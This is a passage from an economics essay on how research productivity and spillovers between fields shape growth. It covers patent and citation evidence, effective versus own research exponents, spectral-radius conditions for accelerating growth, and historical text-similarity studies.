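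The yearly decline that Klüppel and Knott could not attribute to knowledge is harder to interpret. If a firm's knowledge stock consists mainly of its own past research, a general decline like this would appear as firms used up the ideas they all share. Fishing out could therefore be strong across the economy even though each firm benefits from what it already knows.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, separate two steps that Bloom and colleagues combine: turning research into ideas and turning ideas into growth. They matched Census Bureau records of American companies to patents from 1977 onwards and used patents to measure ideas. If ideas had become harder to find, companies should have received fewer patents per dollar of research spending over time.

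Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose across companies as a whole. The magazine Asterisk, describing an earlier version of the work, puts the increase at 50% since 1977, though the data vary enough that the true change could be zero. Companies could have been patenting more trivial inventions, so Fort and colleagues also counted breakthrough patents, the top 5% by how much their text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. Breakthroughs per research dollar rose too. These results are conservative because research spending is adjusted for prices instead of wages, and when real wages rise, an inflation-adjusted dollar buys less of a researcher's time.

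The results depend on which companies are sampled. Ordinary patents per research dollar fell among companies listed on the stock market, the group Bloom and colleagues studied. But listed companies' share of American patents also fell, from 63% to 55%, as invention moved from manufacturing towards information and professional services. The company rows in the table may therefore describe a shrinking and increasingly unusual part of American research.

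Fort and colleagues also estimated how much a company's patents rise when it spends 1% more on research. This figure rose from 0.26% in the late 1970s to 0.48% by 2016. It measures something closer to λ than to β, because it compares different amounts of research by the same company, not different levels of technology. A more relevant test for β is whether companies in general got fewer patents from the same research over time. Fort and colleagues found a clear decline in only two of 18 versions of this test.

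Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas because companies keep some inventions secret, and because looser standards for granting patents could hide a fall in research productivity. Counting breakthroughs helps with the looser standards but not with secrecy, so Fort and colleagues would miss it if unpatented inventions had become harder to make.

Even taken at face value, their results are compatible with a high β for the economy. Patents per unit of research are an absolute measure, and if β were zero they would rise in proportion to the stock of ideas. In an invented example, if the stock triples while patents per unit of research rise by 50%, φ is 0.37 and β is 0.63. If a 1% larger stock of ideas raises productivity by only 0.2%, the β measured in productivity is about 3.2. Patents per research dollar can therefore rise while research productivity, as Bloom and colleagues define it, falls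 steeply, even if the link between ideas and growth does not weaken.

Fort and colleagues found instead that the relationship between growth in a company's patents and growth in its sales per worker was fairly steady over the four decades. After 2002, however, companies grew more slowly than their patents alone would predict. Fort and colleagues suggest that companies may now gain less from one another's ideas, in which case research would still be part of the problem. Asterisk favours another explanation, based on work by Ryan Decker and colleagues, who found that individual firms' productivity grew as fast as before but that less productive firms gained market share.

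If that is right, the economy's β includes obstacles unrelated to finding ideas, such as weak competition. Asterisk points out that crop yields can also stagnate while plant breeders keep producing better seeds, if farmers do not buy them. Chip density is less affected by such obstacles because it measures the chips that companies can make, not how widely people use them. So some of the gap between 0.2 for chips and 3.4 for the economy may come from what happens after the research is finished.

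It would be hard to explain most of the gap this way. Research input in the economy grew 4.3% a year. For β to be as low as 1, ideas would have had to raise productivity by 4.3% a year, with other forces cancelling nearly two thirds of the gain. For β to match the 0.2 measured for chips, ideas would have had to raise productivity by more than 20% a year, with almost none of the gain showing up in the productivity statistics.

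## How ideas from other fields change the exponent

The idea production function for a single field contains only that field's own technology and researchers. But chip engineers also use lenses, chemicals and materials from other fields, and when these improve, the same engineers get more done. An estimate of β that ignores this help will understate how quickly the engineers use up their own ideas.

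### Adding supplier fields to the equation

Let A be the technology of one field, say batteries, and let B and C be the technologies of two supplier fields, meaning fields whose results make battery researchers more productive. The idea production function for batteries becomes

growth rate of A = θ · R^λ · A^(−β) · B^b · C^c

The powers b and c are cross-field exponents. If b is 0.5, a 1% improvement in B makes battery researchers 0.5% more productive. A field with more suppliers has one such term for each. Davidson and colleagues use a network of equations like this one, in which progress in one field can raise research productivity in others. The formula for β below follows from their network equation.

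β now has a narrower meaning than in the one-field model. It is the own β, the percentage by which research productivity falls when a field's technology improves by 1% and its suppliers' technology stays the same.

On a balanced growth path the right side must stay constant, as in the one-field model, but better suppliers now help to push it up. The forces cancel when

λ × growth of R + b × growth of B + c × growth of C = β × growth of A

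Moving the suppliers to the other side and dividing by the growth of A gives

λ × growth of R ÷ growth of A = β − b × (growth of B ÷ growth of A) − c × (growth of C ÷ growth of A)

In the one-field model the left side equals β. An economist who knows only a field's research input and its progress will therefore report the left side as β, whatever the suppliers were doing. This number is the effective β:

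effective β = own β − the sum over suppliers of (cross-field exponent × supplier's growth ÷ field's growth)

Suppose an economy has many similar fields, each with an own β of 3, cross-field exponents that sum to 2, a λ of 1 and research input that grows 4% a year. Because the fields are alike, they all grow at the same rate, g. The balance above becomes 4 + 2g = 3g, so every field grows 4% a year and has an effective β of 3 − 2 = 1. If a field's suppliers stopped improving, its growth would settle at 4 ÷ 3, or 1.33% a year, so two thirds of each field's growth depends on progress elsewhere.

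A field's effective β can change even if nothing changes inside the field. If progress in the fields that supply ideas to battery research slowed from 4% to 2% a year, progress in battery technology would slow to 2.67% a year and its effective β would rise to 1.5. Someone who followed only batteries would conclude that the field had started to run out of ideas, although its own β was still 3.

Inflows can also make one field look harder than another when their research is equally hard. Bloom and colleagues cite a model by Ngai and Samaniego in which some products, such as semiconductors, improve quickly because their β is small, and others, such as the speed of airplanes, improve slowly because theirs is large. But in this example, a field with an own β of 3 and no suppliers would grow 1.33% a year and have an effective β of 3. It would look three times as hard as battery research, though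 the only difference is that battery researchers get help from suppliers.

### When one field expands its research and when all do

Suppose a government speeds up battery research, so that research input there grows 8% a year instead of 4%. Batteries are a small part of the economy, so other fields continue at 4%. The balance for batteries is now 8 + 2 × 4 = 3g, which gives growth of 5.33%.

An economist who had measured the field beforehand would have found an effective β of 1 and predicted growth of 8%. That prediction is wrong because it assumes that the suppliers will speed up along with batteries. Putting the own β of 3 into the one-field equation is also wrong, because it predicts growth of 2.67%, slower than batteries were improving before the government spent anything. The correct forecast uses the own β and adds the inflow from suppliers separately.

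If every field raises its research growth to 8% a year, the suppliers speed up too, and every field grows 8% a year. In this case, the effective β of 1 gives the right answer. The aggregate β of this economy is also 1, since average technology and total research input both grow 4% a year before the expansion.

The middle row of the table shows one intermediate case, in which half the fields expand their research and each field draws equally on both halves of the economy.

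| Fields whose research growth rises from 4% to 8% | Growth of those fields | Growth of the other fields | Extra research growth per extra point of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small field | 5.33% | 4% | 3 points |
| Half of all fields | 6.67% | 5.33% | 1.5 points |
| All fields | 8% | – | 1 point |

The last column starts at the own β and ends at the aggregate β, so the own β applies when only one small field expands, and the aggregate β applies when every field expands.

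If only battery research expands, research input has to grow 16% a year (3 × 8 − 2 × 4) to double the technology's growth rate to 8% a year. After 20 years, the input would be almost 20 times as large. If research in every field were expanding, input growth of 8% a year would be enough, and the input would be less than five times as large.

The difference also appears after a single burst of hiring. If battery companies double their research staff overnight and then go back to adding 4% a year, battery technology's growth rate jumps to 8%, then falls halfway back to normal in a little over three years. The technology ends up 26% better than it would have been. If every field does the same, growth takes about ten years to fall halfway back, because each field's progress makes research easier in the others, and technology ends up twice as good as it would have been.

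The effective β also moves closer to the own β as a field outpaces its suppliers. If research input grew 40% a year, battery technology would grow 16% a year and its effective β would be 2.5. In the extreme case, where battery technology doubles before its suppliers improve at all, battery research productivity falls eightfold, compared with twofold if the suppliers' technology had doubled too. Data from a period when fields progressed slowly together can therefore be a poor guide to what happens when one field suddenly accelerates.

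Drawing a field's boundary more widely changes its own β. If we treat half of this economy as a single field, half of the inflows come from inside it. Its own β is then 2, because a 1% improvement throughout that half makes research there 3% harder, but the internal flows make it 1% easier. For the economy as a whole, nothing comes from outside, so the own β and the aggregate β are both 1. Each of these numbers describes what happens when a different amount of technology improves while everything else stays the same, and none describes research better than the others.

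### Why spillovers matter for forecasts but not for the test

In their study of computer chips, Bloom and colleagues noted that progress in a completely different branch of materials science might lead to an idea that improves chips. They did not see this as a problem, because such spillovers would raise measured research productivity, and they had found that it fell.

This is right for their purpose, because they were only testing whether research productivity is constant. In the economy of similar fields, each field's own progress lowers its research productivity by 12% a year and its suppliers' progress raises it by 8%, so the observed fall is 4%. The suppliers' progress hides most of the fall but could not have caused one.

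The test is less reliable when it finds no fall in research productivity. If the number of battery researchers stayed fixed, their suppliers would still improve 4% a year, and battery technology would grow 2.67% a year indefinitely. Research productivity would be constant and the effective β would be zero, as in Romer's model, even though batteries' own β is 3. Bloom and colleagues found steady research productivity for a few companies and products, but this is therefore weak evidence that ideas in those cases were not getting harder to find.

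Bloom and colleagues note in a footnote that if spillovers were larger at the start of the period than at the end, the contribution of chip researchers would have risen by more than the figures suggest. This cannot happen in the network equation as long as the suppliers keep improving, because even slow improvement raises research productivity. But it could happen if other fields supplied finished improvements instead of better tools. For example, outsiders might have supplied 20 of the 35 percentage points of yearly growth in chip density in 1971 and only 5 in 2014. The industry's own contribution would then have doubled from 15 points to 30, and its research productivity would have fallen 9-fold instead of 18-fold, which is still a steep fall despite the very large drop in spillovers. Bloom and colleagues knew of no evidence that spillovers had shrunk in this way.

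However, forecasting progress in one field requires knowing the size of β, not just that research productivity fell, and inflows can change β a great deal. If progress in other fields had been raising chip research productivity by 7% a year, a fifth as fast as chip density grew, chip research's own β would be 0.4 instead of 0.2, and its r without further outside progress would be 2.5 instead of 5. For its own β to be 1, other fields would have had to raise chip research productivity by 28% a year for more than four decades, which seems far too fast. So inflows could easily have halved the apparent difficulty of chip research, but they probably don't explain why its β is so low.

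Like the correction for faster wage growth, the correction for inflows is much larger in slow fields. An inflow that raises research productivity by 1% a year adds about 1.1 to wheat's own β but almost nothing to that of chips. Wheat breeders probably benefited from outside progress, for instance in genetics and computing, so wheat's own β may be well above the 6.8 that Bloom and colleagues calculated for seed research.

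### When fields depend on one another unequally

Real fields differ in how hard their research is and how much they help one another. In a hypothetical pair, instrument making and chemistry, λ is 1 and research input grows 4% a year in both fields. Chemists depend heavily on instruments, while instrument makers benefit a little from new materials.

| | Own β | Cross-field exponent | Growth if the other field is frozen | Growth with both improving | Effective β |
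|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruments | 1 | 0.5 (from chemistry) | 4% | 6% | 0.67 |
| Chemistry | 4 | 2 (from instruments) | 1% | 4% | 1 |

The two fields have similar effective βs although chemistry's own β is four times as high.

If only chemistry doubles its research growth to 8%, its technology grows 5.33% a year. The extra 4 points of research growth add 1.33 points of progress, slightly more than the 1 point implied by chemistry's own β, because better chemistry improves the instruments that chemists use. A field's own β therefore gives the exact effect of expanding its research only if the field is too small to affect its suppliers, or if the suppliers have no time to respond.

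If instrument making doubles its research growth instead, chemistry grows 6.67% a year. Faster growth in instrument research does more for chemistry than faster growth in chemical research. Liu and Ma (2021), in *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation*, similarly conclude that a planner who values long-term growth should give more research funding to fields central to the network, whose results feed many others. The case is weaker in countries that receive a lot of knowledge from abroad. In the example, chemists in a small country can use foreign instruments, which will improve whether or not their own government funds research on them.

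To see whether such feedback can keep growth going, we divide each cross-field exponent by the receiving field's own β. This ratio is how many percentage points the receiving field's growth rises when the supplier's growth rises by one point. It is 0.5 ÷ 1 = 0.5 for instruments and 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 for chemistry. The feedback matrix is a table of these ratios, with a row for each receiving field and a column for each supplier.

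The feedback in this matrix can be added up in rounds. Without help from other fields, instruments would grow 4% a year and chemistry 1%. In the first round, instruments gain half of chemistry's 1%, or 0.5 points, and chemistry gains half of instruments' 4%, or 2 points. Half of each gain then passes to the other field, adding 1 point to instruments and 0.25 to chemistry, and so on. Added to the starting rates, these gains give the 6% and 4% in the table.

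The spectral radius of the matrix is the average factor by which the feedback grows or shrinks per round, once it has gone through many rounds. Here it is 0.5, because every two rounds cut the feedback to a quarter. In the economy of similar fields it is 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67. Proposition 1 of Davidson and colleagues uses the spectral radius to separate three regimes. If every field's own β is positive, no field makes research harder in another, and all the fields are linked, they work as follows:

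- **Below 1**, the feedback dies out. If research input grows at a constant rate, every field settles into constant growth. If research input is fixed, growth fades towards zero.
- **At exactly 1**, the feedback neither dies out nor builds up, and a fixed number of researchers can sustain constant growth. If the number of researchers keeps rising, growth rises without limit.
- **Above 1**, each round is larger than the last. Growth becomes hyperbolic even with a fixed number of researchers.

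With two fields, the spectral radius is below 1 if the product of the cross-field exponents is smaller than the product of the own βs. For instruments and chemistry, the cross-field product is 0.5 × 2 = 1 and the product of the own βs is 1 × 4 = 4, so the pair is well below the threshold. If the exponent from instruments to chemistry were 6 instead of 2, the cross-field product would be 3 and the spectral radius 0.87. Growth would still be steady, but at 18% a year for instruments and 28% for chemistry. At 8, the spectral radius would be 1, and growth would not settle at a steady rate if the number of researchers kept growing. Above 8, growth would accelerate even without new researchers, although either field would slow down if its own staff stayed the same and the other field stopped progressing.

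Unlike φ, the spectral radius does not depend on how technology is measured. If chemists switched to a measure that grows twice as fast, chemistry's own β would halve, and so would the cross-field exponent from chemistry to instruments. Both products in the two-field condition would then halve, so the comparison between them would not change. The spectral radius is therefore a safer test than the sign of φ of whether a group of fields can accelerate together.

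Adding more fields to the network can never lower its spectral radius. If a single pair of fields is above the threshold, their growth accelerates in the model no matter how many stagnant fields surround them. This conclusion depends heavily on multiplying the suppliers' technologies together, which lets rapid progress in one supplier make up for a lack of progress in another. That may not be possible in chemistry. If chemists need both better instruments and purer samples, better instruments alone will eventually stop helping. The spectral radius would then fall as instruments improved faster than samples, and a calculation from past exponents would not reflect the fall.

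The evidence for the American economy suggests that its spectral radius has been below 1 so far. In an economy of similar fields, the aggregate β equals the own β multiplied by one minus the spectral radius, so it is positive only if the spectral radius is below 1. The economy's β is 3.4, far enough above zero that the feedback between fields was probably much too weak to offset fishing out, even if weak competition or other obstacles account for part of the figure. But this evidence comes from research done by humans, and Davidson and colleagues find that automating research can strengthen the feedback enough to make growth explosive.

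### Whether growth still depends on adding researchers

Economists were arguing about flows of ideas between fields long before anyone applied these models to AI. They disagreed about whether a government can raise the long-run growth rate by supporting research, or whether that rate depends only on how fast the number of researchers grows. In the second case, if people do all the research and a constant share of them are researchers, the long-run growth rate depends on population growth.

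The product-variety models of the late 1990s seemed to show that policy could raise long-run growth. Li (1999), in *Endogenous vs. Semi-endogenous Growth in a Two-R&D-Sector Model*, objected that these models allow little or no useful knowledge to flow between their two kinds of research. One kind invents new products, such as the laser, and the other improves existing products, for example by adapting the laser for surgery. In Li's model, each kind benefits from the other's results, and past progress makes both kinds harder.

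On a balanced growth path, this gives two equations like the one for batteries, one for inventing products and one for improving them. The unknowns are the growth rates of the number of products and of their quality. Because the two equations differ, they have a single solution. In Li's model, both growth rates are fixed multiples of population growth, and the multiples depend only on the exponents. A research subsidy can raise the level of technology but cannot change its long-run growth rate.

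The exception is when the two equations are identical and so can't determine both growth rates. This requires two coincidences. More products must make both kinds of research harder to exactly the same degree, and so must higher quality. The product-variety models assume both. In them, a 1% rise in the number of products makes both kinds of research 1% harder, while higher quality makes neither harder. If the population grows 1% a year, so does the number of products. Quality grows 1% a year if half the researchers work on it, but 3% if three quarters do. A government could therefore raise growth permanently by moving researchers from inventing products to improving them.

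*Growth and scale effects* (Li 2002) extends the argument to any number of kinds of research. Computers, for instance, improve through faster chips, larger memories and better screens, each with its own researchers. If there are k kinds, policy can affect long-run growth only if at least k exact coincidences hold. Li concludes that the more realistic the model, the less likely policy is to have this effect.

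Whether the exponents meet Li's conditions exactly matters in the very long run, but for a forecast covering a few decades, exponents that nearly meet them work as well. Suppose the product-variety models are slightly wrong, so that a 1% rise in the number of products makes quality research only 0.9% harder, and a 1% rise in quality makes it 0.1% harder. Quality must then eventually grow 1% a year however researchers divide their time. But if quality is growing 3% a year when the number of products is already growing steadily, its growth will take about 290 years to slow to 2%. The stronger argument against the product-variety models is the evidence that research on individual products gets harder.

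In Li's model, a single field's own β can also be misleading. In the one-field model, an own β below zero makes growth accelerate until it becomes infinite. In Li's model, growth can still be steady because the other kind of research can slow it. Suppose inventing products has an own β of −0.1, and a 1% rise in quality makes inventing 0.5% harder because a new product has to match the quality of those already on sale. Suppose also that improving products has an own β of 0.9, and a 1% rise in the number of products makes improving them 0.5% easier. If the population grows 1% a year, the number of products and their quality both grow 2.5% a year. Both kinds of research then have an effective β of 0.4, which hides the potential explosion in inventing and the strong diminishing returns in improving.

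Li cautions that the whole argument relies on a model with constant exponents, although firms partly decide how much they learn from others. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal found in 1989 that a firm's research also improves its ability to use knowledge from elsewhere. Incentives could therefore change the cross-field exponents over time, and Li leaves open whether they might push the exponents towards the special values that allow policy to affect growth. If incentives did this, the objection that such values would be an unlikely coincidence would not apply, because the values would not have arisen by chance.

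Gray and Grimaud (2016), in *Using the Salop Circle to Study Scale Effects in Schumpeterian Growth Models*, defend the view that policy can raise long-run growth. They accept that knowledge flows between sectors, and ask whether this must make larger economies grow faster, a prediction that the historical record contradicts. In their model the sectors lie around a circle. As in the product-variety models, the number of sectors grows in proportion to the population, so the number of researchers in each sector stays constant. How much these researchers add to knowledge depends on a pool of existing knowledge from their own sector and from any others whose results reach them.

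If every result reaches every sector, a larger economy gives each researcher a larger pool of knowledge, and growth rises with population. If no results leave their sector, population doesn't affect growth. Gray and Grimaud's main result covers the case in between, where results reach a fixed number of sectors. For example, if half the sectors produce knowledge that reaches ten sectors, including their own, and the other half produce knowledge that stays in its own sector, the average pool is 5.5 times a single sector's knowledge, whether the economy has a thousand sectors or a million. In this case, subsidies that put more researchers in each sector raise growth permanently, and knowledge still flows between sectors.

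This shows that flows between sectors are compatible with policy-driven growth, but it does not answer Li's point about coincidences. Gray and Grimaud assume that the knowledge a sector adds is exactly proportional to its pool. In the example, this gives each sector an own β of 0.82 and cross-field exponents that also sum to 0.82, so the spectral radius is exactly 1. If new knowledge were instead proportional to the pool raised to the power 0.9, the aggregate β would be 0.1, and policy could no longer raise growth permanently. Growth in each sector would slowly fade away, as in the near miss above, unless the number of researchers per sector kept rising.

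Gray and Grimaud also allow for general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the microchip, which affect every sector. These restore the link between population and growth, though Gray and Grimaud call it weak because such technologies are rare. The strength of the link depends on their number, not their share of all sectors. It can therefore be weak for a long time, but it strengthens as the economy grows. If one sector in a thousand produces a general-purpose technology, an economy of a thousand sectors has one, and doubling the number of sectors raises the pool by only about 15%. Each further doubling raises the pool by a larger percentage, and in an economy of a million sectors, doubling the number of sectors nearly doubles the pool.

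They suggest that knowledge could spread less widely because of growing complexity, or because specialisation may leave researchers in a large economy with less in common with people in other sectors. Either change would make the cross-field exponents depend on the size of the economy. A β measured when researchers could easily use one another's results would then be too low for a later period when this was harder.

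## Measuring how much one field draws on another

The cross-field exponents in the examples so far were invented. To measure one directly, an economist would have to speed up progress in a single field, keep everything else the same, and see how much more productive researchers in another field became. Nobody can run that experiment, so economists look for records of knowledge passing between fields, such as citations, and check whether fields made more progress after the fields they draw on advanced quickly.

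Two fields can also progress together without learning from each other, for instance because both got cheaper computers. Existing studies rule out many such common causes and show fairly convincingly that knowledge flows between fields, but they have not yet produced a cross-field exponent that a forecaster could use without adjustment.

### Predicting patents from citations

Patents cite relevant earlier inventions, so citations show which fields draw on which. *Innovation Network* (Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr, 2016) used 1.8 million American patents to test whether these links predict later progress.

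The study first measured how often patents in each field (the receiving field) cited patents in every other field (the suppliers) between 1975 and 1994, with a separate rate for each age of the cited patent, from one to ten years. It then applied these rates to the suppliers' more recent patents to predict patenting in the receiving field. If a supplier produced 1,000 patents in 1990, and 2% of such patents typically led to a patent in the receiving field seven years later, the supplier added 20 patents to the receiving field's prediction for 1997. Finally, the study compared the predictions with actual patenting from 1995 to 2004.

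For example, the field of nuclear and X-ray technology produced patents at a similar rate to chemical coatings in 1975–84. About a quarter of the nuclear field's outside knowledge came from electrical measuring and testing, while coatings drew a similar share from miscellaneous chemical technologies. Over the next decade, patenting grew much less in electrical measuring than in miscellaneous chemistry. After 1995, patenting in coatings grew twice as fast as in the nuclear field.

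The strength of the relationship depends heavily on which fields are compared and how:

| Comparison | Rise in actual patents when predicted patents rise 1% |
|---|---|
| 36 broad fields, no controls | 0.8% |
| 36 broad fields, allowing for each field's usual size and for changes common to all fields | 0.85% |
| 353 narrow classes, with the same allowances | 0.3–0.4% |
| Narrow classes, ten-year totals | 0.35% |
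| Narrow classes, ten-year totals, compared only within the same broad category | 0.19% |
| Narrow classes, growth in patenting since the previous decade | 0.10% |

The drop from 0.35% to 0.19% suggests that part of the relationship came from booms across whole categories, such as computing. The results also depend on keeping at least some computer and communications fields in the sample. Most of the predictive power came from the ten classes that a field cited most, so someone estimating inflows can probably focus on a short list of classes.

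Acemoglu and colleagues tested for common causes by also predicting a field's patents from the fields that cite it. If a boom had lifted a cluster of related fields, the citing fields would have predicted its patents as well as the fields it cites. They found that the cited fields accounted for most of the predictive power, as expected if knowledge flows from the cited field to the citing one.

However, their equation leaves out research input. Suppose supplying fields produce 10% more patents and the receiving field then produces 8.5% more. If companies also hired 5% more researchers to exploit the new opportunities, patents per researcher rose only 3.3%. Only that 3.3% increase belongs in a cross-field exponent.

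Liu and Ma corrected for this in a study of 95 American industries by controlling for each industry's own research spending. They measured outside knowledge by combining ten years of patents from other industries, with more weight on the industries cited most. An industry produced about 0.56% more patents when this measure rose 1%, and 0.43% more when its own accumulated research spending rose 1%. Patents in the industries that cite a given industry had no detectable effect on its patenting. Patents in the industries it buys from also had no detectable effect once Liu and Ma controlled for the citation network, which makes it less likely that shared customers or supply chains explain the result.

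Liu and Ma also used research tax credits, which differ between American states and change at different times. An industry concentrated in a state that raises its credit will do more research for reasons unrelated to scientific opportunities in the fields it supplies. When they used only the variation in supplier patents that research costs could predict, the figure was 0.58%, almost the same as before. This estimate could still be biased if an industry and its suppliers cluster in the same states, because the credit would then affect both. Controlling for research spending removes part of this problem.

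In a similar test across many countries, the figure was only 0.16%, or 0.23% when estimated using tax changes. Liu and Ma suggest that knowledge flows more slowly across borders because of language and culture, and because some foreign technology is unsuitable. A figure estimated within one country may therefore be too high for a field that relies on foreign suppliers.

### How long knowledge takes to arrive

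Liu and Ma estimate that the effect of a supplier's patents on patenting elsewhere halves about every four years. In their model, the same rate of decay determines how quickly a receiving field benefits when a supplier permanently speeds up its research. The receiving field gets less than a third of the eventual benefit to its research productivity within two years, half within about four, and three quarters within about eight. A two-year forecast that applied the full exponent to a sudden jump in a supplier's output would overstate the benefit more than threefold.

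The delay matters much less when the supplying fields improve steadily, because their stock of knowledge was growing as fast four years ago as it is today. This makes past data easier to use, but years of smooth growth provide almost no evidence of how a field would respond if another field suddenly sped up.

Distant fields seem to take longer to use new knowledge. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, 38% of the citations a patent receives after one year come from outside its own class, compared with 49% after ten years. They counted only ten years of citations, so they would have missed discoveries that took longer to be used. Assuming the same delay for all supplying fields will probably make it too long for closely related fields and too short for distant ones.

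### Why a 30% citation share is not an exponent of 0.3

Liu and Ma's growth model uses citation shares directly as exponents. If 30% of the citations in battery patents go to chemistry, chemistry has an exponent of 0.3 in the equation for batteries. This is convenient for studying how to divide a given amount of research between fields, as Liu and Ma do, because that only requires knowing which of the fields it draws on matter most to each field. Forecasting growth also requires knowing how much those fields matter in total, which citation shares can't show.

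Citation shares can't be used as exponents, partly because exponents depend on units and citation shares do not. Suppose 30% of the citations in camera patents go to chips. If an engineer counts transistors along a line instead of per unit of area, the measured growth rate of chips halves, and the exponent from chips to cameras must double to account for the same progress in cameras. The citation share is still 30%, so it cannot equal both exponents.

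Citations also record only the help researchers got from earlier work. A patent lists the inventions it built on, but not the easy ideas that earlier inventors had used up. Citations within a field are therefore weak evidence about its own β, which includes the effect of this fishing out.

Even if a citation share measures how much one field has helped another, it doesn't measure how much further improvement in the first field would help the second. Biologists might constantly cite work on microscopes although better lenses would no longer help them. A field that files many small patents can also collect more citations than one that files a few important ones or keeps its inventions secret.

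The patent regressions come closer to measuring an exponent. If a supplier accounts for 30% of a field's predicted patents, the results of Acemoglu and colleagues imply that 1% more patents from that supplier goes with 0.03% to 0.26% more patents in the receiving field, depending on the comparison. To convert the supplier's patents into technology, suppose they rise 0.5% when its technology improves 1%, a figure chosen only for illustration. A 1% improvement in the supplier's technology then goes with 0.015% to 0.13% more patents in the receiving field. These figures still include the effect of any extra hiring in the receiving field.

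Liu and Ma also set the exponents on a field's own knowledge and on all other fields' knowledge to add up to exactly 1. They chose this total so that a constant number of scientists could sustain steady growth, as in Romer's model.

The table shows what other totals would mean in an economy of similar fields, where 70% of each field's citations are to its own work and 30% are to other fields. It divides each total in the same proportions, as Liu and Ma do.

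| Total of the exponents | Own β | Sum of cross-field exponents | Aggregate β | Spectral radius | Growth with a fixed number of researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.23 | fades |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | steady |
| 1.2 | 0.16 | 0.36 | −0.2 | 2.25 | accelerates |

The citation data are the same in every row. They would also be the same if fishing out raised the own β to 3.4 while the cross-field exponents stayed at 0.3. The aggregate β would then be 3.1, the value for the American economy in the 2020 version of Bloom and colleagues' paper. Liu and Ma set the total to 1 before looking at any data, which puts the economy in the middle row. Their exponents therefore cannot show whether growth would fade or accelerate. They treat the total as a simplification, and their appendix includes versions with other totals.

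The regressions cannot measure the missing total either, because they control for changes that affect all fields in the same year to rule out common causes. If better computers made researchers in every field 5% more productive, this control would remove the entire gain from the estimate, even though the gain came from knowledge flowing from computing to other fields.

### Working back from industry growth rates

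Another method is to measure how fast industries improve and work out which exponents would produce those rates. Ngai and Samaniego (2008), in *Research and Productivity Growth Across Industries*, did this for 14 types of capital goods in the United States, from computers to buildings. They inferred productivity growth from quality-adjusted prices, since products that become cheaper relative to others are probably improving faster.

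In Ngai and Samaniego's model, research input eventually grows at the same rate in every industry. If λ is also the same everywhere and industries do not learn from one another, then β times the growth rate of productivity must be the same in every industry. Productivity grew about 20% a year in computers and 1.8% in buildings and other structures, so β must be about a tenth as large for computers as for structures. Ngai and Samaniego put φ at 0.96 for computers and 0.57 for structures, which makes β 0.04 for computers and 0.43 for structures.

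Their equations also allow for exponents between industries. They set all of these to zero before fitting the model, because patents in every industry mostly cited other patents in the same industry. But a supplier that improves very quickly can have a large effect even if its exponent is small. Computers improved about 20% a year, so if the exponent from computers to structures were 0.1, the inflow would raise research productivity in construction by about 2% a year. Construction improved only 1.8% a year, so its own β would then have to be about 1.5 instead of 0.43. The published value is therefore an effective β rather than an own β, even though the model was fitted assuming no inflows.

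This method cannot separate knowledge flows from common causes. Cheaper energy or better management could raise an industry's growth, and the model would attribute the gain to the industry's φ. The method also cannot show delays, because it uses steady growth rates.

Ngai and Samaniego restrict the exponents less tightly than Liu and Ma do. They want a model in which total output grows steadily, as it has in the United States for more than a century, while individual industries grow at different rates. With their values for the other parameters, a weighted average of φ across capital goods must stay below about 0.87. The limit is lower than 1 because research also uses equipment, which becomes cheaper as the industries that make it improve. φ for computers is above the limit, which the model allows because the limit applies only to the average.

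They calculate an average φ of 0.76 from the actual growth of the American economy, assuming that growth is steady. The figure is therefore not independent evidence that growth will stay steady. It also depends on research input continuing to grow at the rate that population and cheaper equipment allow.

Ngai and Samaniego changed their explanation of why productivity growth differs between industries. In 2008, they attributed the differences mainly to φ and reported that differences in λ could not reproduce the range of productivity growth. *Accounting for Research and Productivity Growth Across Industries* (2011), a later version of the work, attributes them mainly to diminishing returns to research activity, which means differences in λ. They had given the reason for the change in a 2009 version of that paper, where the model predicted the wrong pattern of research spending if φ varied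 enough to explain productivity growth.

Steady growth rates alone are not enough to distinguish a high λ from a low β. Data on research spending help, but only when combined with assumptions about how companies decide what to spend. The φ values from 2008 are therefore weak evidence about how much any industry draws on past knowledge, whether its own or another's.

### Measuring similarity between texts

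Citations are of little use for the period before the nineteenth century, because authors then rarely recorded their sources systematically. Joel Mokyr (2002) argued that modern growth began when theoretical and practical knowledge started to reinforce each other during the eighteenth century. Koschnick (2026), in *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?*, tested this using about 300,000 titles of English publications and short descriptions of patents from 1600 to 1800. Propositional knowledge is knowledge of how the world works, as in astronomy or chemistry, and prescriptive knowledge is knowledge of how to do things, as in navigation or instrument making.

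Titles were longer then, averaging 55 words, and worked much like abstracts. Koschnick used a language model trained on historical English to compare their meanings. He estimated how innovative each title was, and how much it drew on the other kind of knowledge, by comparing it with earlier and later ones in different fields. He checked the measure of innovativeness against historical patent citations.

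In the early seventeenth century, titles that drew more on the other kind of knowledge were at most as innovative as the rest of their field. The relationship turned positive around 1740 and held in both directions by the middle of the eighteenth century, as Mokyr had argued. If cross-field exponents behave the same way, they can change sign over a century or so, and a constant exponent would describe such a long period poorly.

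Koschnick compared titles within the same subject and year, so a general rise in innovation could not produce the result. Another possible explanation was a change in writing style, which might make texts resemble one another without sharing ideas. He therefore repeated the test with fields that should not matter, such as poetry, drama and travel writing, and found no similar pattern. The results also held after a language model rewrote all the titles in a simpler style. Differences between authors are harder to rule out. A talented author might both read more widely and have better ideas, even if the reading did not improve the ideas.

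The results are elasticities that relate how innovative a title is to how much it borrowed. Cross-field exponents are also elasticities, but they relate researchers' productivity to the level of technology in the fields they draw on. Koschnick notes that the results do not show how much knowledge people produced. They show when the relationship changed, but not how long a particular idea took to pass from theory to practice.

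A positive loop in this sense also may not sustain growth on its own. If both kinds of knowledge had an own β of 1 and the cross-field exponents were 0.2 in each direction, each would help the other, but the spectral radius would be only 0.2, so the feedback would soon die out unless more people took up research.

### New ideas from pairs of old ones

The exponents discussed so far measure how much outside knowledge helps a field, but not how it helps. In 1998, the economist Martin Weitzman proposed that new ideas come from combining old ones, much as a plant breeder crosses two varieties to get a third. Thomas Edison, for example, thought of an electric lighting network by combining the light bulb with the existing system for distributing gas. The ideas can come from very different fields. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) gives the example of the Hubble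 Space Telescope, whose first images were blurred. Scientists sharpened them with existing algorithms, which doctors later adopted for early medical screening.

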